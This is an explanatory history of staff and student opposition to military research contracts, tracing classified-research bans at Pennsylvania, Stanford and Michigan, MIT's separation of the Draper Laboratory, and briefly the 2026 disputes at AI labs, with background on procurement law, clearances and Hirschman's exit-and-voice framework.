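# Employee dissent and defense contracts in technology research organizations, from the 1960s universities to the AI labs

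## Defense contracts, the organizations that take them, and the ways staff object

Since the 1960s, researchers, engineers and students, mostly in the United States, have repeatedly tried to stop their organizations from doing military work. Students and faculty fought over secret research on campus during the Vietnam War. In the 1980s, scientists pledged to refuse money for missile defense. In 2018, Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a military program that applied machine learning to drone footage. In 2026, the dispute reached the AI labs, the organizations that build the most capable AI models. Dissent here means opposition by an organization's own researchers, staff or students to its military work, whether they voice it publicly or only internally.

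The customer in nearly all these disputes is the Pentagon, the US defense department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In fiscal year 2024 it committed $445 billion to contracts, while all other federal agencies together committed $310 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Five companies, led by Lockheed Martin, received 30% of the Pentagon's total. The best-known disputes have mostly happened at other organizations. People who join Lockheed Martin know that it sells weapons, but people at a university or a search company can plausibly say that they joined for a different purpose.

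### The organizations

In a university department, professors largely choose their own problems, find their own research money and publish what they learn. US policy calls most of this work fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A professor who dislikes military money can choose not to apply for it. Disputes start over the military money that colleagues accept or the military work that the university houses.

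A university may also run a whole laboratory for the military, as MIT does with Lincoln Laboratory. Lincoln is a federally funded research and development center, which a contractor operates and a federal agency pays for. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counted 41 of these centers, ten of them sponsored by the Pentagon, and put federal research spending at all 41 at over $31 billion in fiscal 2024. At the Pentagon's centers, the sponsor must approve all work before it goes on the contract, so a university decides whether to run such a laboratory but has much less say over its research program. University Affiliated Research Centers are a looser arrangement. They must include education in their mission and have more freedom to compete for other contracts. All 15 have military sponsors, and in fiscal 2023 federal commitments to a single center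 ranged from $355,000 to $963 million.

Contract institutes that are independent of universities do similar work. RAND runs a center for the Air Force called Project Air Force, according to Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers* (2021). The Aerospace Corporation runs another Air Force center, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*. These institutes have no student body or faculty senate, so a laboratory that separates from its university loses most of the people likely to object to it.

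A technology company sells much the same product to the military as to its other customers, so its engineers may build a general tool and learn only later that an army uses it.

Some AI labs are part of larger companies and others are independent, which affects who signs their defense contracts. Google DeepMind is part of Google, but Google Public Sector, the arm that sells to governments, won the Pentagon contract with a $200 million ceiling in July 2025 (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). DeepMind researchers who object to a deal of that kind are objecting to a contract that another part of the company holds. Anthropic is an independent company that both trains the Claude models and signed the Pentagon agreement for them, so its staff work under the same management that signed the agreement.

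### Grants, contracts and "other transactions"

People on campus often use "military funding" to mean several different legal instruments. The United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) distinguishes them by purpose. An agency must use a procurement contract when its main aim is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. It uses a grant when its main aim is to support a public purpose, such as research, and it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect to be, it uses a cooperative agreement. A laboratory with a Navy contract is therefore selling the Navy something, while a physicist with a Navy grant is receiving support. Dissenters have objected to both, but contracts are easier to object to because the military is a customer that wants a product.

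AI labs often work under another instrument, called an "other transaction". These are binding agreements for research, prototypes and the production that follows a successful prototype, and many of the usual procurement laws do not apply to them. The Pentagon counted 496 such actions in fiscal 2017 and 4,391 in fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). In 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year prototype agreement of this kind, under which the Pentagon may spend up to $200 million but has not promised to spend that much. The exemptions give the parties more freedom to negotiate terms, which could include limits on use that dissenting employees want. But they also remove rules meant to make government contracts transparent, so employees may find it harder to learn what their employer agreed to.

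A prime contractor deals with the Pentagon directly, and subcontractors work for the prime. A company can therefore do extensive military work, and be in the news for it, without holding a government contract itself. Anthropic's models, for instance, reached classified networks partly through Palantir, a data-analysis company that built Claude into its own military software. A pledge never to contract with the Pentagon would not by itself rule out such indirect work.

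### Who can end a contract

Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor mostly cannot cancel a government contract, though employees who demand that their employer "cancel the contract" usually assume that it can. An agency may end a contract for convenience whenever that serves the government's interest, but contractors have no such right, according to *What Happens When a Government Contract is Terminated?* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Agencies reported nearly 40,000 terminations in fiscal 2024.

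A contractor that stopped work because its engineers objected would risk termination for default. Depending on the contract, the agency could then buy the same work from someone else at the contractor's expense. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Rights and Responsibilities of Parties to Federal Procurement Contracts* (2015) describes these remedies and two other government powers. Standard "changes" clauses let the contracting officer alter specifications by written order, within the general scope of the contract and possibly without the contractor's consent. Many contracts also contain options that let the agency extend the term or buy more, and only the government can decide whether to use them.

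This is a large part of why managers who want to give way tend to offer non-renewal, which means letting a contract run to its end and not seeking the next one. Non-renewal breaks no obligation, but the work continues for months or years after the announcement, and where options remain, the agency has a say in when it ends. A subcontractor's duties are to the prime contractor, under whatever terms the two agreed, and the parties to an other transaction may write their own exit terms. At contractor-run federal centers, the chance not to renew comes up infrequently. Their contracts last up to five years, and after a review the agency may renew them for up to five more. Gallo notes that one Energy Department laboratory, Pacific Northwest, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

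Who can refuse a defense contract depends on the type of organization. At a university, the president and trustees sign contracts, but the faculty has a recognized voice in research policy and many professors have tenure. At a company, the executives and the board decide. Engineers have no vote, and in the United States they can usually be fired for refusing an assignment. In a lab that belongs to a larger company, even the head of the lab may have to persuade a superior at the parent company.

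### Secrecy

Classified research is research whose content or results may go only to people with a government security clearance. A presidential directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), still affects classified research at universities. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the agency must control it by classifying it, and must decide whether to do so before it makes the award. A university can therefore know before it signs whether a project will be classified, which makes a rule against classified projects fairly easy to apply. A rule against *military* projects is much harder to apply, because somebody has to judge what each project is for.

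Organizations, like individuals, need clearance for classified work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, neither a contractor nor its employees may see classified material until the government has found the organization eligible. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the organization, which cannot apply for itself. The organization's senior management official must also hold a clearance. A prime contractor needs clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only the subcontractors will handle classified material.

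Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know before seeing classified information. The employees most likely to protest usually lack clearance and cannot check what the work is, and colleagues who can check are not allowed to tell them. Petitioners therefore rely on press reports and managers' assurances, and managers can reply, sometimes correctly, that the petitioners have misunderstood the project.

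### How people object

The easiest form of dissent is signing a petition or open letter, which shows management how many people care. Refusing an assignment is riskier because the objector could lose a job or funding. The missile-defense pledges of the 1980s were public refusals of this kind, made in advance. In a work stoppage, people stop working temporarily, as some MIT researchers did for a day in March 1969. Occupying a building or office was the characteristic student tactic that year. Staff can also leak internal documents to reporters, which draws in customers, politicians and possible recruits whom the employer would rather not involve.

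Some staff object by resigning, and others by organizing. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori left over military contracts already in force, not over speculative fears about AI. On November 12, 2026, two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support among DeepMind staff to trigger a ballot. About 1,000 people would qualify for membership if the effort succeeds, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a report in WIRED. Unlike a petition, the ballot would legally oblige the company to respect its result.

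The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for staff dissent in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A person who objects to what an organization is doing can protest from within, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Loyalty keeps people in place long enough to try voice first. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying voice and then exit. He campaigned within Google against a Pentagon deal, took his case to senior people including Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and left after Google had signed.

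Several of these tactics combine exit and voice. Someone who refuses an assignment leaves the project but keeps the job. A strike is a temporary exit that staff use as voice. A credible threat to resign can make a complaint much stronger, but once the person leaves, the organization has one fewer critic.

Hirschman wrote about customers, members and citizens rather than employees, according to Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a set of notes on his book. *Employee Voice Before Hirschman* credits Freeman and Medoff (1984) with first applying his theory to workers. Most people assume that a firm will try to respond when its customers' preferences change, but they can't assume the same of an employer and its staff. *Hirschman and Voice* therefore argues that power needs closer scrutiny in employment than in the marketplace. Dissenters' bargaining power is the harm they can do to the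 organization, or spare it, by what they do next. A petition signed by a thousand employees whom the company could replace in a month may carry less bargaining power than one signed by ten employees whom it could not replace that quickly.

Voice can also become less effective when an organization makes hearing it routine. Hirschman took an example from the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War, where officials treated a doubter as the resident devil's advocate, listened to him at intervals and discounted his views. A company forum for ethical concerns can let managers handle objections in the same way.

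### What can come of it

Dissent has led to quite different results, which newspapers tend to report alike as victories or defeats:

- Management issues a statement or orders a review. The work goes on in the meantime.
- The organization cancels a contract before its end, or chooses non-renewal.
- A university separates a laboratory, making it legally independent. The university no longer runs the work, but the work continues. Protesters have sometimes asked instead for conversion, which would keep the laboratory and turn it to civilian problems.
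- The organization adopts a general rule that covers future work as well as the contract in dispute. A university's ban on classified research is one example. A company's published principle, a statement of what it will or will not do, is another, and the company can change it on its own.
- The parties write a contract restriction, a term that limits what the customer may do with the technology. This needs the customer's agreement. In 2026 the Pentagon sought the opposite from AI companies, wording that would allow "any lawful use".
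- Nothing changes, or the employer fires the dissenters.

Three questions help in comparing them. What changed on paper? How long did the change last? And did the military work continue somewhere else?

The answers often conflict. A university can formally separate from a laboratory, and stay separate for half a century, while the same engineers go on designing the same guidance systems nearby. That is a success for dissenters who wanted a university free of weapons work, but not for those who wanted fewer weapons. Whether the work continued is the hardest question to answer, because programs change names and contractors, and much of the record is secret. Even a clear formal change may owe more to a budget cut or a new law than to protest.

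| Years | Organization | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Stanford University | Applied Electronics Laboratory |
| 1969–1970 | Stanford University | Stanford Research Institute |
| 1969–1973 | MIT | Instrumentation Laboratory, later Draper Laboratory |
| 1985–1986 | US universities | Strategic Defense Initiative pledge |
| 2018 | Google | Project Maven |
| 2018–2025 | Google | AI Principles |
| 2019 | Microsoft | HoloLens contract with the US Army |
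| 2021–2024 | Google and Amazon | Project Nimbus |
| 2024–2025 | Microsoft | No Azure for Apartheid |
| 2026 | Anthropic | "Any lawful use" dispute |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind | Pentagon agreement and union drive |

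## Bans on classified research at universities

During the Vietnam War, a number of American universities stopped taking contracts for classified research. Supporters on campus had two different reasons. Some held that a university exists to spread knowledge and should not house work that its researchers can't publish. Others held that it is wrong to help build weapons, or to help fight that particular war, whether or not the results are secret. Many people believed both, and the protests combined them, but they lead to different rules. A professor who cares only about openness has no objection to a military radar study that appears in a journal, but a pacifist does.

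Faculties mostly wrote their rules around openness. Such a rule can remove secret projects, but it doesn't touch military research that anyone may read.

### Pennsylvania

The University of Pennsylvania held two contracts for secret research on chemical and biological weapons, Spice Rack for the Air Force and Summit for the Army. Herbert Spiro, a political scientist there, asked the university to screen contracts before signing them in a letter to the editor, *Secret Research at Universities* (The New York Times, 1966). He called opposition to the war a separate issue. His model was Harvard, which, except in all-out war, avoided secret government research and would not administer security clearances.

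The University of Pennsylvania's administration stopped short of a ban. *Pennsylvania University Clarifies Its Policy on Secret Research Contracts* (Schumach, 1966) reported a plan for a faculty committee of eight to advise the president on any new contract that limited publication. Existing contracts would stand because, according to the provost, David Goddard, the university had no right to cancel one unilaterally. He estimated that the controversy involved fewer than 20 of about 800 contracts.

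President Gaylord Harnwell then tried to move Spice Rack and Summit to the University City Science Center, a nearby research park. This only annoyed opponents further, who saw it as a way to keep the projects unofficially under university control, according to Horning (2012), an archivist's guide to the papers of an administrator involved. According to *Changing Times* in The Pennsylvania Gazette, protesters sat in at College Hall for three days in 1967, and the trustees afterwards voted to disassociate the university from both projects.

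In February 1969 students occupied College Hall again, this time for six days, over the Science Center's military contracts and its displacement of local residents. According to the University of Pennsylvania Archives' *The 1969 College Hall Sit-In*, the protest ended when the trustees accepted a commission on land and housing, with seats for residents and students. The protesters had also demanded an end to war research at the center, but the commission's job was to review development plans.

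### Stanford

The dispute over classified research at Stanford began in May 1966, after news of covert CIA contracts at other universities led students and faculty to ask about their own. The administration admitted that the Stanford Electronics Laboratories had spent eight years studying electronic communications and surveillance with CIA money, and also did classified work for the armed services. Fifty people picketed the administrative offices, according to Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, the fullest history of the episode.

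A faculty subcommittee spent the next year surveying the classified projects. In September 1967 it reported finding little evidence that security restrictions had eroded academic values, and it largely reaffirmed existing practice. It also defended letting students work on classified contracts, arguing that excluding them would be paternalistic.

Stanford became more selective about classified research after its faculty began reviewing new proposals case by case early in 1967. The Michigan Daily's *More Schools Spurn Military's Secrecy* (1967) quotes William Baxter, a law professor who led a group proposing tighter limits, as wanting to stop "the contracts that make you lie" about one's research. He said the CIA had tried to negotiate terms that would have required Stanford to deny that a project existed. The university also turned down a foreign-aid contract for a physics program in Argentina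 because the funding agency wanted the right to bar publication. These objections were all to secrecy rather than to weapons work.

The Stanford students who forced the issue in 1969 wanted more than a ban on classified research. At a mass meeting on April 3 they formed a coalition, soon known as the April Third Movement. Its *Guidelines for Research at Stanford and SRI* (1969) called for an end to classified research, chemical and biological warfare research, counterinsurgency research, and all applied military research and development. Only the first demand was about secrecy. The demands applied to both the university and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract institute that Stanford owned and that did much more military work than the campus did.

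On April 9 the students seized the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where most of the classified work took place, and held it for nine days. They opened a child care center in one laboratory and a Red Guard Book Store in another, and used the building's print shop to publish exposés of the laboratory's contracts. They debated taking the classified files but decided to leave them alone, according to news releases collected by A3M Reunion, the movement's archive. The occupation ended after President Kenneth Pitzer threatened suspensions. He then closed the building for a week, even to its staff.

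About 8,000 people came to an outdoor rally on April 18 and voted overwhelmingly to commend the movement for drawing attention to the research. Joseph Pettit, the dean of engineering, hoped to prevent restrictions he thought would be hasty or unworkable, so he announced that his school would take no more classified contracts and would end its present ones as fast as it could. That didn't satisfy the opposition. On April 24 the academic senate passed guidelines that in effect banned classified research on campus.

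Faculty members had already been debating the matter for three years when students occupied the building. But a committee that had a year to consider it had recommended almost no change, and the senate acted fifteen days after the occupation began. The earlier deliberations therefore seem unlikely to explain the senate's action.

Leslie estimates that contracts worth about $2 million no longer qualified. The movement counted six such contracts in the electronics laboratories, worth $2.2 million. Stanford held $16.4 million in military contracts that year, so the ban affected roughly an eighth of the total. By the fall one of the classified laboratories had shut. Twenty-five of its staff had left for SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts with them, and six others had gone into business for themselves. If all the contracts they took were among the banned ones, then about 40% of the banned work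 by value moved to an institute a couple of miles away, which the university was by then preparing to sell. The movement had warned in its April guidelines that a separate SRI could take on "quite possibly the same projects" that Stanford was refusing, with professors as consultants.

### Whose academic freedom?

Frederick Terman, a former provost who had built up Stanford's engineering school, thought that a ban would itself violate academic freedom. He and William Rambo of the electronics laboratories argued in 1966 that if professors may choose their own research, they may choose classified research. Terman also doubted that bans worked. He said that Harvard publicly refused classified contracts but let its professors do the same work as consultants or through joint programs with MIT, which some would call hypocrisy and others expediency.

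Rambo added that the secrecy was overblown. Nearly all the laboratories' faculty and a third of their students had clearances, and the building's guard was elderly and unarmed. But the other two thirds of the students could not have read everything their own teachers wrote, which weakens his defense.

Spiro's letter contains a good reply to Terman. He conceded that scholars need never publish their findings, but argued that those who join a university join a shared effort to develop knowledge. That effort suffers when the university has to guard classified papers and apply national security standards to academic life. People who wanted to do military research had many other places to do it. Goddard, the Pennsylvania provost, drew a similar distinction between university contracts and projects that professors take on by themselves. This distinction answers most of the charge of hypocrisy.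 A university can refuse contracts for secret work without policing what its professors do as consultants, but it then has to accept that the secret work will continue.

The April Third Movement went further. It argued in its guidelines that academics already accept limits on research, since they may not endanger human subjects however valuable the results would be, and it considered a limit on research that destroys life to be the same sort of restriction. The movement saw the pattern of funding as the larger threat to academic freedom, because close to half of the money for American science came from the Pentagon.

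Terman's argument works better against a ban on weapons research than against a ban on secrecy. The senate's guidelines set a condition on the contracts the university would sign but left researchers free to choose their subjects. The condition was still a burden for anyone whose subject was mostly classified, and some people objected on moral grounds. Thomas Donahue, a University of Pittsburgh physicist with a secret project of his own, said in 1967 that much secret research was defensive, that some of it had to happen in universities, and that a complete ban would be "morally indefensible". But a ban on military research would have restricted far more people, and the movement wanted a review board to enforce it, with the power to veto contracts and end existing ones, so it is not very surprising that a senate of professors preferred the rule about secrecy.

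### What remained at Stanford

To see what defense work remained after the ban, some Stanford students in a student-run course examined every Pentagon contract active at the university on February 9, 1971, nearly two years after the senate's vote. *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers, 1974) reports 111 contracts: 96 for research, worth $12.6 million, and 15 for development, worth $1.5 million. The total was $14.1 million, compared with the $16.4 million that Leslie gives for 1969. The two totals may not count the same things, but the $2.3 million difference is about the size of the classified contracts.

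The students compared professors' descriptions of their projects with the military sponsors' descriptions in Pentagon files, and the two often differed greatly. One physicist was studying amorphous semiconductors, materials whose atoms lack a regular crystal order. In its file, the Army linked the work to night-viewing devices. The physicist replied that "absolutely no connection" could be made between the two. The Army's chief scientist for research was unbothered and said that "basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder."

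Other contracts had a clearer military use. One on aerodynamic noise fitted an Army effort to make helicopters harder to hear. Under two development contracts, Stanford engineers worked on devices that delay a microwave signal by turning it into a sound wave, and a trade journal of the time explained how such devices could feed false distances to an enemy's radar. Students had occupied a building to stop electronic warfare research, but the new guidelines did not restrict it as long as the engineers could publish. The Pentagon kept the secret part, a classified list of technical objectives, and contract officers had to match a proposal to that list before recommending money for it. They did not have to send the list to Stanford.

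The Pentagon had a reason to exaggerate the military relevance of the research in its files. The Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the military budget for fiscal 1970, barred it from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function, so officials needed to show Congress such a relationship. In its reply to the students, the Pentagon said professors hadn't described military relevance in their proposals because it didn't ask them to. But Glantz and Albers did not rely only on the descriptions in the files. They also considered how the Pentagon chose projects. It received between four and ten proposals for each one it funded, and a proposal had to have both scientific merit and usefulness to a military laboratory. Each professor could be doing honest, disinterested physics while the military decided which physics got done. The semiconductor physicist later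 protested that his work was no likelier to help night vision than if a civilian agency had paid for it. He may well have been right about his own project, but that doesn't mean the Army chose projects without regard to their military use.

### Michigan

In 1967 it became public that the University of Michigan was taking part in a counterinsurgency project in Thailand. The following year, the university's governing board, the regents, adopted guidelines that barred classified research whose specific purpose was "to destroy or incapacitate human beings". A committee of nine professors and three graduate students reviewed proposals against the guidelines. The guidelines did not address whether researchers could publish the results, according to The Michigan Daily's *'U' faculty responds to regents* (1972).

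Rules about a project's specific purpose turned out to be easy to satisfy, because they gave a lot of room to whoever wrote down the purpose. Michigan's Willow Run Laboratories developed infrared and radar sensors, and American aircraft were using such sensors to find targets in Indochina. Chudwin (1971), in *Electronic battlefield*, asked the laboratories' director, William Brown, whether this was weapons work. Brown replied that anything could count as weaponry, "even toilet paper", and that sensors aren't ordnance, though he agreed that they show where ordnance could be used.

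In March 1971 two history professors, Sam Warner and Ernest Young, led a petition and a week-long fast against classified research. The faculty's Senate Assembly took up the issue but switched to a rule about secrecy, which it passed overwhelmingly on October 18. Three Willow Run researchers appealed to the whole faculty of about 2,700. *Subverting Senate Assembly*, an editorial in the student paper, called this a desperate end run. The appeal failed on November 22, when the full faculty accepted the policy at a meeting.

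The version that went to the regents in early 1972 would have barred any contract, federal or private, that held back publication for more than about a year. That limit left companies time to file patents, but it did not accommodate classified military research, because the government did not set dates for declassifying it.

Robinson (1972) reported in *'U' officials recommend amended research plan* that Willow Run accounted for 90% of the university's classified projects, and that the administration wanted to exempt it from the proposed restrictions. At the regents' open meeting on February 17, Regent Robert Brown accused the faculty of basing permanent policy on one war. Warren Norman, who chaired the Assembly, said that the proposal had merit regardless of one's views on Vietnam. The regents rejected the proposal the next day.

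In March they approved a weaker one. It kept the one-year limit for federal research, left private contracts unrestricted and exempted Willow Run, which the university hoped to hand over by the end of the year. Only four classified projects, worth about $336,000 and involving ten professors, were outside Willow Run, and most were on radar and ways to defeat it. Looking back that September in *the big 'U' and the big war*, Robinson (1972) thought that everyone had lost sight of the original subject, as an argument about war research became one about academic freedom and then a power struggle between the faculty and the regents.

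The weapons clause survived for another fifteen years, but it applied only to classified research, so a Michigan professor could do openly the same work that the rules forbade in secret. In 1987 campaigners asked the regents to extend the clause to all research. *Roach discusses research issues* (Kleine, 1987) reports that Regent Thomas Roach objected that this would be impractical and would infringe academic freedom. In April the regents instead abolished the clause, a change that Lincoln (1987) reported had angered both students and faculty. A version of Terman's argument, which had failed at Stanford when students opposed secrecy, succeeded at Michigan, where they opposed weapons research.

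### The rules today

Stanford has kept its ban, although a local newspaper reported in October 1969 that the university might rescind it. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969) still carries the date of the April 24 vote and was last revised in 2016. Stanford University's *Openness in Research Checklist* tells staff that no research program requiring secrecy may take place there, apart from exceptions listed in the policy. Stanford University's *Principles Concerning Research* says that scholars should be free to choose their subjects and to seek support from any source. A Stanford engineer may therefore take Pentagon money if others can see the results. In 1991 the dean of research, Robert Byer, credited the rule with keeping most military-linked money in basic research, according to Stanford University News Service's *Panel debates conversion to non-Defense research funding*.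 Some students now want the ban removed. A writer in The Stanford Review calls it hypocritical because, in the writer's view, the university obscures where its foreign money comes from.

The University of Michigan's policy, last updated in 2020, is much looser. The university must always be free to disclose that an award exists, who is funding it and roughly what it is for. It also may not accept unreasonable limits on publication, but classified research is exempt from the publication rule if it doesn't compromise the educational mission and its purpose is "clearly in the public interest".

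Michigan's clearance to handle classified information lapsed in 2011, when the last projects that needed it ended. Hu (2019), in *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Federally Classified Information*, asked the regents to reinstate it for two Navy-sponsored engineering projects and assured them that the results would be publishable. Members of the committee overseeing the work needed Secret clearances. On April 24, 2026, the regents used their emergency procedure to raise the requirement to Top Secret, according to the University of Michigan Board of Regents' *Report of Emergency Action Taken* (2026).

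The resolution names no project, but Michigan is planning a computing facility with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and officials of both institutions have confirmed that it will mostly serve classified weapons research. Rohde (2026), in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, objects that the facility will increase secrecy and reduce collaboration, and that it will draw researchers and students toward the weapons laboratory's questions and away from civilian ones. The second objection is close to what Glantz and Albers found at Stanford, and it would hold even if everyone could publish. Michigan's policy gives her some basis for the first objection. For the second, it offers only the public-interest test, which is applied by the researchers seeking the award and the administrators above them.

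## Separating a military laboratory, or converting it to civilian work

Stanford could absorb the loss of its classified contracts, but some universities ran large laboratories where so much of the work was secret that the same rule would have gutted them. People proposed either separating these laboratories from their universities, which would leave the work unchanged, or converting them to civilian work.

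Many of the protesters wanted conversion, because they objected to the missiles themselves and cared little whether MIT employed the engineers designing them. They mostly got separation, which was much easier to arrange because a separated laboratory keeps its military customer and doesn't have to find someone else to pay its staff, as a converted one does.

### March 4, 1969

The MIT dispute started in the physics department. In the fall of 1968, graduate students having dinner at Joel Feigenbaum's house wondered what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the Vietnam War ended. They scaled the idea back to a one-day stoppage and took a draft statement to several professors. Murray Eden, an electrical engineer who joined the planning, tells the story in his introduction to *March 4*, Allen's (1970) collection of talks.

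The students wanted professors involved partly for their prestige, and the two groups soon annoyed each other. Many students saw the faculty as well-meaning but timid. The professors were afraid of damaging MIT and more than once called a student proposal irresponsible. In January the organizers agreed to split, with the Science Action Coordinating Committee, mostly students, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, mostly faculty, each running its own sessions.

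Even the proposal to stop work for one day upset people. On January 21 several senior administrators said that some of the professors listed as sponsors had not had a chance to approve the draft and would object to its call for a stoppage, according to MIT's *Minutes of the Academic Council* (1969). Three sponsors wrote to the journal *Science* that they did not intend a strike against their employer, according to The Washington Post's *Spreading Research Strikes Score on the Wrong Target* (1969). Other professors suggested that MIT's president, Howard Johnson, might call an official convocation, which would have made the day something like a holiday.

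Accounts differ on how that ended. According to Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power*, a review written fifty years later, the faculty group persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection, which greatly weakened the strike. Eden wrote that the talks about a convocation failed and that the faculty group kept its call to stop research. His version is probably more reliable, because he was one of the organizers and wrote within a year of the events.

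The faculty statement asked scientists to find ways to turn research away from military technology and toward environmental and social problems. It outlined a conversion for the whole country but named no laboratory that should convert and no source of money. MIT's provost, Jerome Wiesner, had already doubted in December that a single day with little follow-up would achieve much. Eden conceded that even a halt to all basic research would embarrass the government but, at least in the short run, would not affect the industries that supplied the war.

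### The Pounds panel

The students followed up with a more specific target. MIT ran two big laboratories off its main campus. The Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by Charles Stark Draper in the 1930s, designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's submarine missiles. Lincoln Laboratory worked on radar and other military electronics. The two accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*. MIT received $108 million from the Pentagon, more than any other university, and only $17 million of it went to research on campus.

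The students concentrated on Poseidon, a Navy missile that could deliver several warheads. They expected it to speed up the arms race, and they planned a march on the Instrumentation Laboratory for April 15. According to *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), Draper met them and invited a group to lunch, and the march became an open-air discussion. The book is the laboratory's own history, and two of the three writers took part in the events, so the account is detailed and rather proud in tone.

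On April 21 the Science Action Coordinating Committee asked Johnson for a moratorium on weapons research. He refused but appointed a panel of 22, led by William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school. Its members included students, professors and laboratory staff, among them Hoag. While the panel met, MIT accepted no new classified projects but continued its existing military projects.

The panel recommended a partial conversion to civilian work. In its first recommendations, that spring, it proposed that the laboratories start domestic and social research gradually, cut back secret military work, and refuse to develop prototype weapons except in a grave national emergency. It also proposed a standing committee to advise Johnson on which projects to accept. In its final report that fall, the panel still assumed that both laboratories would remain part of MIT, and it asked for less classification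 and closer links with the campus.

People on both sides disliked this. Draper called the investigation an "inquisition". The linguist Noam Chomsky, who sat on the panel, wanted a stricter rule that would have confined the laboratories to defensive and deterrent systems. He later recalled that radicals and conservatives had both wanted the laboratories to stay at MIT. The radicals wanted this because people at MIT could see what a laboratory on campus was doing and object to it. Morgan and colleagues also note that many of the student activists did not want separation.

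### A trial of conversion

On October 22 the faculty voted 450 to 11 to try the panel's plan. Johnson told the meeting that MIT would not renew the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance. But he said he was unsure he could find enough money for the new civilian work, and that if he couldn't, MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories completely, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969).

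For the trial, the executive committee of the MIT Corporation, the university's governing board, set a rule that MIT should take on no new obligations to design and develop systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons". MIT could continue advancing technology that had defense applications. The rule depended on how close a project came to a finished weapon, not on whether it was secret or connected to the war in Vietnam.

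Radical groups saw no reason to wait. An article reproduced in Science and Revolution called MIT's plan "phony conversion". The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* reports that in November, 375 protesters blocked an entrance to the Instrumentation Laboratory for three hours, until several hundred police, some with shotguns and dogs, dispersed them.

On January 1, 1970, MIT replaced Draper as director with Charles Miller, a 40-year-old civil engineer who applied computers to urban systems, and renamed the laboratory after Draper. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* describes a retirement, but Draper told The New York Times, "I was fired." He said he had no objection to a laboratory for urban problems, but asked why MIT should tear down what it had already built. He suggested that a lack of civilian funding would drive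 some researchers away.

During the trial, a committee under the chemist John Sheehan, who had been a faculty sponsor of March 4, reviewed the two laboratories' proposals against the new rule. People called it the "Morals Committee". The Navy was then starting work on Trident I, the successor to Poseidon, and the Draper Laboratory considered designing the missile's guidance system key to its own future. MIT delayed deciding whether to release the laboratory's proposal because the project might not meet the new rule. This is the clearest case in the dispute of dissent hindering a particular weapon.

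Johnson ended the trial on May 20, 1970. He announced that Lincoln's programs complied with the rule and Draper's did not, so MIT would separate from the Draper Laboratory. Some MIT officials, worried about money and publicity, tried and failed to reverse the decision.

Conversion had lasted about seven months, very little time to find new customers for a laboratory of roughly 2,000 people. The timing was also bad because NASA was cutting its spending there. Half the staff had worked for NASA at the peak of Apollo, so much of the laboratory was already civilian. MIT's *Report of the President* (1972) lists the new civilian work as of mid-1971. It included a contract with Fiat on controlling factory processes, and about four senior staff worked full-time on clinical research. The laboratory still had 1,714 people and spent $46 million that year.

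It is hard to say how much the protesters influenced the decision. The reviewer in Bunk doubts that March 4 had much effect, and argues that the administration took the idea seriously only once students began trying to storm the building later that spring. Morgan and colleagues mention no such attempt that spring, only the lunch, and they date the blockade to November. The Corporation had already adopted the weapons rule by then, and Johnson said the May decision relied heavily on it. The blockade therefore can't explain the rule, although the radicals had announced their November plans in advance and MIT's leaders knew trouble was coming.

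### Draper and Lincoln afterwards

The separation took three years. A new board, under MIT's vice president for research, Albert Hill, had three aims: a future for the laboratory that its staff and sponsors could accept, enough money for MIT to avoid a critical financial loss, and a reasonably fast separation. The board did not aim to reduce weapons work. It considered selling the laboratory to its employees, with their retirement fund as capital, or making it a division of a large defense contractor. It chose an independent nonprofit corporation because it believed that the laboratory's value lay in its people and their ideas, and that a nonprofit was most likely to preserve their working environment.

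The other arrangements also left the work undisturbed. The government agreed to transfer all the contracts from MIT to the new corporation, with help from John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, who later joined the laboratory's board. Staff kept their benefits and their access to MIT's libraries and athletic facilities. Draper came back as president. In 1971 the Navy gave the laboratory overall responsibility for the Trident I guidance system, the project that had been in doubt under Sheehan's committee. The laboratory was then still legally a division of MIT, which had decided a year earlier that such work did not belong there. It became independent on July 1, 1973.

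Trident I entered service in 1979. The laboratory also designed guidance for the Air Force's MX missile, which first flew in 1983. That same year, the laboratory began full-scale development of the guidance for Trident II. Morgan and colleagues describe independence as good for business because decisions were easier without MIT's hierarchy and the laboratory could charge a fee on its contracts to build up reserves.

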